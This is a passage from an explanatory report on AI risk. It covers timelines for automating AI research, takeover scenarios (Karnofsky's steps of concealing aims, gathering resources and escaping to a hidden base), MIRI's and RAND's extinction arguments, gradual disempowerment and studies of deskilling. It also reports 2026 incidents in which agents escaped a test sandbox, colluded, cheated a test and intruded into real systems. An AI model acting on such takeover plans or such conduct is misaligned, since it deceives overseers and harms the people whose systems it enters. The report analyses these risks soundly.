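Cotra presents this as evidence of how powerful AI assistance has become. It is also evidence of how much the shortage of chips limits that assistance, since ten times the labour yields only twice the progress.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), a response to METR's assessment, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed and the third somewhat stronger. His view of the second, where chips could become the bottleneck, has hardly changed. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless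 without more chips. But a limit could still appear at several times today's pace, and some algorithms may work only at scales of training that nobody can reach with existing chips. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

Karthik Tadepalli published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later reconsidered. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a cause of the acceleration, and argues that growth in computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, AI labour has contributed less than METR supposes, and the feedback loop is weaker.

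Training a new model can take months, and researchers can't benefit from a better training method until the training is finished. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows mathematically how this delay limits growth, which can't reach infinity by a definite date unless the time each generation of AI takes shrinks towards zero. A graph in the version on the website of Forethought, a research group, shows that if every generation takes the same time, the curve never becomes vertical, however large the improvements are.

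Ord's result rules out some of the most dramatic predictions, but it still allows progress much too fast for governments to keep up with. Suppose every generation takes three months, and the first multiplies performance by two, the second by four, the third by eight and the fourth by sixteen. Performance would rise about a thousandfold in a year, even though each generation took as long as the last. Ord describes an overlooked class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

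Eth and Davidson think companies could also shorten the loop, since better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, added training time to its model in August 2026. The change made very fast transitions less likely but did not rule them out.

### Work that resists automation

If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. With Anthropic's figure of 26% in place of 90%, it would go only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold gain in labour would then be possible only if AI also greatly sped up the work in which people still take part, or if researchers had shifted to methods that rely more on what AI does well.

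The remaining work is likely to be the hardest to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can complete software tasks around 20 times longer than in METR's usual tests when the tasks are cheap and easy to verify, but only a third to half as long when they are chosen at random from work inside AI companies. Much of AI research is hard to verify, including the choice of which experiments to run, a skill that researchers call taste. There is some evidence that AI is catching up at this too. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though on problems whose answers could be checked.

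An AI that surpassed every human at AI research might still be worse than people at many other things. AI companies can produce endless data about programming, but learning to negotiate a peace or run a hospital may require data that only real peace talks and hospitals can provide. Many sceptics expect progress to stall at this point, and Tadepalli argues that METR's assessment has no bearing on whether it will.

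More measurements may not end the disagreement. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) attributes the split to different assumptions about how AI research works, which lead people to interpret the same evidence differently. If the automated share of research rose from 26% to 80%, for instance, one expert might conclude that full automation was close, and another that AI had automated only the easy tasks. CSET warns that an intelligence explosion may therefore be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

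### When might superintelligence arrive?

Forecasters usually predict full automation of AI research first and superintelligence afterwards. Lermen (2026) reports that Pachocki expects an automated research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reluctantly concluded that there is a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

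The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts, and their dates have moved a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo used one of the group's methods to forecast when AI could automate coding. He estimated that AI let programmers at the leading companies work at twice their unaided speed, a gain of 1. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times the unaided speed, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to May 2028.

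The date depends heavily on the starting figure. A METR study put the speed-up as low as 1.04, though METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If the gain starts at 0.04 and the doubling time stays the same, the date moves to about April 2030.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply revised their forecasts in November because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to this report's definition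 of superintelligence.

Several simpler methods gave Lifland and colleagues similar dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gave the second half of 2027. Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gave late 2027, and its staff's estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group's previous model had also failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues admit that they don't know why it was wrong. They also admit that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

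Others have brought their dates forward too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030, but he also describes many sceptics. Tadepalli considers superintelligence in 2027 unlikely, and Davidson is less convinced of an explosion than Lifland's group. But Davidson says automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it didn't keep accelerating. In the table above, when software has an *r* of 0.8, each doubling in efficiency takes longer than the last, yet the software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in about six years.

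## Could AI systems take control by force or deception?

AI systems start out as software on computers that people own and can switch off, so to take control they would have to gain power over those people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described how this could happen in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He considers only whether AI systems could take power, leaving aside why they would seek it, which depends on the goals they acquire in training.

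### The steps of a takeover

Earlier accounts of an AI takeover relied on superintelligence. Bostrom imagined a machine so much more capable than people that it could break into computers anywhere, manipulate anyone and invent weapons no army could resist. Karnofsky thinks AI systems with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

His argument begins with people building many AI systems because they are profitable. Companies use them throughout the economy, and perhaps let them operate robots and military drones. At this stage, the systems gain influence without taking anything by force.

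The systems then obtain resources of their own. They could earn money by trading or doing research and use human helpers to rent computers and buy property. They might deceive or threaten some of these helpers and win over others by promising them good treatment after the takeover.

All this time, the systems conceal their aims. People would shut down any system that rebelled alone, so the systems do their jobs well until they can act together. Karnofsky compares this to the period before a revolution, when people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government but rise up quickly once they see a chance of success. Bostrom calls a machine's sudden change from obedience to rebellion a "treacherous turn".

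Finally, the systems need an advantage that people can't reverse. If most of them run in a few known data centres, people can shut those down or attack them. Karnofsky therefore expects the systems to seek a base of their own. It could be hidden, or dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they already do with some small countries. From there, the systems could build up military force until they could defeat everyone else.

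This is a long plan with many ways to fail. A bank could notice the payments, a helper could go to the police, or one AI system could report the others. Karnofsky admits the details are speculative, but he argues that people shouldn't count on any single defence, such as switching off servers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, has described a similar scenario.

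Running fewer AI systems might not remove the danger. If human-level AI used only a small part of the world's computing power, an AI that escaped would have little competition for the rest. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted by Karnofsky, describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, recruit people to rent more computers, and multiply from there.

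### How many AI systems could there be?

Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just finished training can therefore use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many from figures in an earlier report by Cotra. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second:

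10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to train the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run a copy was ten times higher, which by itself would reduce the total to 30 million. But Karnofsky notes that using all of the report's central estimates would give a larger total than his, because training would also take more computing power.

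Estimates for real companies have been lower so far. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the company could deploy about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. It compared this output with human work in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the output would match the thinking of 80 million people. But in METR's software tests, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work. By that measure, the output would match the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people.

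GPT-5 could do only some of the tasks that people do, so Epoch AI did not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. The estimate is also more than a year old, and OpenAI's spending on computing had doubled in the year before Epoch AI made it.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its computers. Each copy would think 50 times as fast as a person. If speed can make up for numbers, the copies together would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

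Even that is only about 1% of the world's working-age population. To defeat humanity, the systems would have to be much better than people at something decisive, or keep multiplying for some time without anyone stopping them.

Large numbers would also help AI systems take control only if the systems cooperated. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so some systems would help people resist the others. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power gives people no protection if AI systems have different goals from people and are willing to work together against them. But systems from rival developers might have little in common, and the first to propose a rebellion would risk exposure. Karnofsky's reply is more convincing for copies of a single model, which share any flaws it has and may do much of the work in an industry.

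### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, make the strongest version of the argument. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) takes the same position and adds that an aggressive enough policy response could still prevent the catastrophe.

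MIRI first argues that AI will not stop at the human level. Within about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from losing every match against even the weakest professionals to beating the best every time. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI therefore expects AI to far exceed the best human scientists soon after matching them.

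Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win. They compare it to a strong chess program, which will obviously beat a novice even though the novice can't predict its moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons to expect that a superintelligent machine would drive a defeated humanity extinct rather than let it survive in servitude or in whatever space was left. The machine would have other uses for the energy and materials that people need, and exploiting them on a large enough scale would make the Earth uninhabitable, even if the machine had nothing against people. It would also have a reason to remove people because they could build a second superintelligence that might seriously rival it. People would have nothing to offer in trade, since the machine could build something better at any human job. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect it to keep people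 as pets, because they think its preferences would be so strange that something other than healthy, happy humans would satisfy them better.

These reasons cast strong doubt on the hope that a machine would keep people because they were useful, but they are weaker against the possibility that it would care about people slightly. A machine that controlled the resources of the whole solar system could preserve humanity using a tiny fraction of them, so even a faint preference for doing so might be enough.

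The evidence from Go is also a little more hopeful for people than MIRI's account suggests. In 2023, an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 of 15 games. He used a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to look for one. A machine that is superhuman overall may have similar weaknesses, but in a real conflict people would have to find one in time to use it.

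### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND, a US research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether AI could physically kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They assumed that the AI was trying to kill people and asked whether it could succeed. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

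The team considered three routes. The table combines Vermeer's account with passages from the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | People are too numerous and too spread out, even for all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads |
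| Engineered pandemic | The team could not rule it out | Isolated communities would escape infection |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Yes, in principle | The attacker would have to hide chemical production on an industrial scale |

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The AI would then have to reach the survivors while the power stations and factories that kept it running were shutting down. Heating the planet with potent greenhouse gases came closest to disproving the hypothesis, but the team found it unclear what AI would contribute. The team adds that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

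The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. Vermeer stresses that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

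Vermeer opposes stopping AI development because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases. These measures would also help against a human attacker.

### Taking control without killing everyone

Conquerors rarely need to kill the whole population. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, cites the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that AI could likewise take control by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

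The reply is right about a limit of RAND's study, since a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. But the Dutch surrendered to an enemy whose army was already in the country. AI would need a comparable way to enforce its orders, through robots or people who obeyed it. Unlike humanity in this scenario, the Netherlands also had allies, who freed it five years later.

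The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three routes, and that a machine much more intelligent than the researchers might think of others. That is true, but researchers can't test a method that no one has thought of. One reader of the reply asked for a single concrete counterexample, arguing that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools. The Observatory concedes that calculations can do little to prove or disprove such scenarios.

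### Would people get a chance to intervene?

Richards and colleagues argue that a takeover would have to pass several "checkpoints" at which people could stop it. AI has no body to hunt people with, so it would need control of weapons, and governments would first have to build those weapons and connect AI to them. It would need more electricity and computing power, but "data centers do not build themselves". To do without human workers, it would need capable robots, and Richards and colleagues think robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. They accept that AI might manipulate people into helping it, and suggest preparing people for this as companies already prepare staff for phishing, with training and detection software.

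A Dartmouth undergraduate challenged them in *A response to the Richards et al.'s "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk"*, arguing, like Hendrycks, that rivalry gives countries an incentive to hand more and more authority to AI. If so, people may see a checkpoint and go past it anyway. Every checkpoint also looks like ordinary progress at the time, such as a larger data centre or a better robot, and an AI that concealed its aims would give nobody a reason to stop there. The checkpoints would be more useful if governments decided in advance what to do at each one.

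Intelligence also doesn't give anyone power by itself. The most powerful people in a country are seldom the most intelligent. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster can't replace that testing. A machine that designed a new weapon would still have to build it, test it and wait for the results.

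The comparison with powerful people is not very reassuring, because differences in ability between people are small compared with the gap between AI and humans that worries MIRI, and even a genius can be in only one place at a time. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about them, and about AI systems without bodies for the same reason. Pinker's argument is stronger, since experiments do take time, but it applies mainly to new technology. Much of the takeover Karnofsky describes relies on things that already exist, such as money, computers and people who will work for pay.

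The reply from Dartmouth concedes that an unarmed person in a cage with a hungry lion would die, no matter how intelligent they were. So the disagreement is partly about whether people can keep AI confined.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of them already had the right answer but had concluded that it would not be enough, so they carried on for days without improving their scores. They had the same fault as Bostrom's paperclip machine, which keeps measuring paperclips that are almost certainly fine.

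Some of what happened resembles the early steps of a takeover. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agents cooperated, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately, and that hundreds took part in the intrusion. Some abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and information useful to the group, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July did not realise what was going on.

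However, the agents were far from the united population that Karnofsky imagines. They got in one another's way, and some refused to take part because they judged the intrusion unethical. OpenAI also ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. When it later tested a model with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, attempts of this kind became rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI's monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it was not active during the original test.

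The incident is good evidence that agents can escape confinement and work together in ways no human directed. It is much weaker evidence about the later steps, because the agents were pursuing a test score rather than power over people, and OpenAI was able to stop them once it understood what they were doing. Their goal is only partly reassuring, because even with such a trivial goal they broke into a real company.

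OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" and paused training for two weeks. On 18 August, Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold. The company had strengthened its security by then, but on 20 September another agent got around internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for a second time. Kahn adds that the company had meanwhile acknowledged dozens of other unauthorised actions by its agents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

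Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

When OpenAI paused training a second time, it said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In late October it resumed training with tighter security and no internet access for its most advanced models (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Keeping models off the internet is practical during training, but it would be much harder once they go to customers, many of whom want agents that can use the internet for them.

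## Could people lose control by coming to depend on AI?

Customers who want agents to use the internet for them could gradually hand over other tasks too, until AI systems made most of the important decisions. This could happen without any system escaping or deceiving anyone. It would be a case of gradual disempowerment, which alignment alone might not prevent.

### Getting what people can measure

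Christiano described an early version of the idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. People want less crime, for example, but a police force measures reported crimes. His argument implies that AI systems trained to reduce that number would become very good at lowering it but much less good at preventing crime. They could lower it by suppressing complaints or hiding police failures.

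At first, people would notice such tricks and choose better measures. But as society became more complex, people would find this work too hard and leave it to AI systems that also pursued measurable goals. Investors would still own shares in profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was having an effect on the world. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper". People would really get richer for a while, and well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, so there might never be a moment when everyone saw that humans had lost control.

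The essay also describes a more violent ending that resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn. In it, AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating during a war or a cyberattack, when people depend on them too much to recover from so many failures at once. Even this could happen without bloodshed. For example, generals might find that an automated army ignored their orders and that every way of regaining control relied on the same machines. Dependence could therefore help AI systems take over, as well as cause people to lose control without a takeover.

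### Why economies, cultures and states serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to whole societies. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work, and people can refuse to do it or do it differently. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI could remove the need for human workers even if no laws were repealed.

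People influence the economy as workers and as customers. Companies have to offer wages and conditions that people will accept, and they make most of their products for people who spend those wages. If AI did most of the work, people would earn much less in wages, and companies run by AI might sell mainly to one another.

People could lose influence even while growing richer. Suppose people receive all income at first, but total output then doubles every five years while their income doubles every twenty. After forty years they are four times as rich, but output is 256 times as large, so their share is less than 2%. The rest might go into data centres, power stations and factories whose purposes few people chose or understand. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people with too little influence might eventually be unable to get even the basic necessities of life, which could happen if AI-run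 companies outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people to create and spread stories, songs and beliefs. This gives some protection against harmful ideas, because people tend to abandon beliefs that visibly ruin their holders' lives. The protection is far from perfect, as the history of religious war shows. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them with readers. If machines did most of the creating and spreading, ideas could spread whether or not they benefited people. Some companies already profit from videos that people regret watching, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue such harmful rewards more effectively than people do.

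States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a ruler who mistreats all of them risks losing revenue and protection. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, which obedient machines would have done. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy.

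Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test of this claim. Many are autocracies whose rulers need little from most citizens. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a state needs its people's taxes less. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and defend its borders, while Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a state that doesn't need people for these or any other tasks.

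A problem in one system would make the others harder to correct. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying, and AI-written media could persuade voters that regulation would make them poorer. A government that relied on taxes from those companies would be reluctant to restrain them. Paying everyone a state income to replace lost wages would be a sensible remedy, but it could create a new dependence, because people would rely entirely on a state that no longer needed them.

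### How people come to depend on AI

People can come to depend on AI because they lose a skill, because their rivals leave them no choice, or because everything around them relies on it.

Losing a skill is the most familiar risk of depending on AI. A doctor who lets software read scans may get worse at reading them herself. She can usually recover the skill with practice, as long as someone can still teach it. Aguirre, a physicist, warns in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) of an extreme case in which people stop understanding the systems that society runs on and rely on AI that they can't comprehend.

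A company may keep all its skills and still be unable to use them because its rivals' AI works faster. Like Hendrycks, Aguirre argues that competition will force people to delegate to AI. He thinks this has already begun with students, who feel pressure to use AI for assignments because their classmates do, and with artists and programmers, who would otherwise lose work to cheaper rivals.

Aguirre illustrates where this could lead with a military commander and a chief executive much like the one in Hendrycks's story. Both get results from their AI systems but understand very little of how the systems achieve them. The systems' advice keeps turning out to be good, so their jobs eventually amount to clicking a button to approve it.

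Aguirre adds that people would find it hard to take back control from AI that works much faster than they do. He asks readers to imagine running a company in which everyone else works 100 times as fast. One eight-hour day for the chief executive would be 20 working weeks for the staff, so a decision she postponed until the next morning would be months out of date.

People can come to depend on AI even without competition, once it becomes part of their infrastructure. If hospitals, payments and food deliveries all ran on the same AI systems, switching those systems off would harm nearly everyone, including people who never chose to use them. Aguirre expects people to discover one day that they can't turn off the AI systems in charge, just as they can't turn off oil companies, social media or the internet. His examples show that a technology can become very hard to remove without being more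 intelligent than people.

### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

Nobody can run an experiment to test whether a whole civilisation would lose control by depending on AI. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic papers and listed "irreversible change" among 13 kinds of large-scale risk, but it did not assess whether the papers' claims were plausible. The direct evidence is about individuals, and some of the best comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies.

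These doctors, called endoscopists, look for growths that could turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while they work. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 59.1% of patients when they used the software and 46.6% when they didn't.

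*Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines how doctors who have become used to such software perform without it. The study covers 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI (Rogelberg, 2025).

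The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed along with the software. For example, if the doctors tended to use AI on the patients most likely to have growths, they would have found fewer in the remaining patients without becoming less skilled.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

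| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start. Six of the 13 doctors had got worse, five had improved and two had not changed.

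Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The decline in Poland may therefore have been a temporary habit of looking less carefully, which would end once the doctors stopped using the software. This is plausible, but the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were also still learning their job, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

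Students may be more vulnerable than doctors, because they often use AI before they have learned the skill. In a randomised trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it then scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam taken without it. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm, so the effect depended partly on how the tool worked.

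All these skills are narrow, and people can relearn them. They matter to the larger argument mainly because people need skills to supervise AI. A doctor who can't find a growth without the software also can't tell when the software has missed one.

### What do people hand over to chatbots?

Some people delegate much more personal matters to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic and two other institutions, and two of them had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

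They define a person as disempowered in a situation if the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts in ways that don't fit their values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly tell her that the land is scrub, pressure her into giving nature less weight than she really thinks it deserves, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

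To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The ratings measure only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did afterwards.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. The researchers found signs that users had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like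 "it wasn't me".

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. In one pattern, users asked Claude dozens of times in a conversation what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

Sharma and colleagues think they have probably undercounted actual harm, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Their ratings are also rather imprecise. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating that is one level off can label a moderate case severe. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why,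 and it may simply be that different people were leaving feedback.

A few users clearly give up their own judgement to a chatbot, but this is far from humanity losing control of its future. By the researchers' definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her own values. The people of a country could likewise count as empowered, because they have true beliefs and authentic values, while having no say in their government.

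Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two problems might be connected. Before AI competes with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who work alone. If the people with AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, a growing share of important work will drift away from what people care about. The study doesn't test whether this is happening.

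### Haven't people depended on technology before?

Most people in rich countries can't grow their own food and would soon be in serious trouble without electricity, yet they haven't lost control of their future as a result. Losing a skill often does no harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS.

People have also noticed dangerous kinds of dependence and corrected them. In 2015, the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars because an enemy might jam or hack GPS. In 2009, the autopilot of an Air France jet disconnected over the Atlantic, and the crew lost control of a plane they could have flown by hand. All 228 people on board died. Regulators then urged airlines to give pilots more practice at manual flying. Even so, automation has made flying much safer overall.

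This history is good evidence that losing skills to machines need not be a disaster. But in each case people kept the more important job of deciding whether relying on the machines was working. Naval officers judged that GPS was vulnerable, and accident investigators worked out what had gone wrong in the cockpit. Sharma and colleagues think that a lost skill disempowers people when they need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgement. If people relied on AI for these too, they might not notice that their dependence needed correcting.

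Earlier technologies left people with bargaining power. A power station needs engineers, who can go on strike, and its owners need customers who earn wages. The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe begins when AI can also do the engineers' work.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

Some experts expect AI to do nearly all the work without changing who is in charge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "replacement doctrine". On this view, people would still take part in the economy, even if only as owners of capital and consumers. They would also keep their votes, and AI systems would have no legal right to money or office.

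The example of retired people makes this view more plausible. They do no paid work, but they own property, vote in large numbers and have often persuaded governments to protect their pensions. Their influence therefore doesn't depend only on being useful.

However, pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to be old themselves. They also rely on other people to staff the courts that protect their property and to count their votes. In a fully automated state, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, and machines would run the courts and elections.

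Legal ownership may also be of little use to people who can't follow what is happening to their property, as with Christiano's investors. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital would not save people from losing power. British landowners, for example, kept their titles and much of their land during the nineteenth century, but power gradually passed to people who understood industry. Most people would start in a worse position than the landowners, because they own very little apart from their ability to work.

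Voters have a better chance than owners, since everyone has a vote and the losses would be widespread. People who had lost their jobs to AI could elect a government that restricted it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that several accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption could fail if angry voters elected such a government.

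Christiano expects such a backlash too but doubts it would succeed. He thinks popular movements for reform would lack a clear target, and any country that stopped automating would fall behind others economically and militarily. Voters could therefore have real power over their own government and still be unable to change course unless rival countries did too.

### Could aligned AI protect people?

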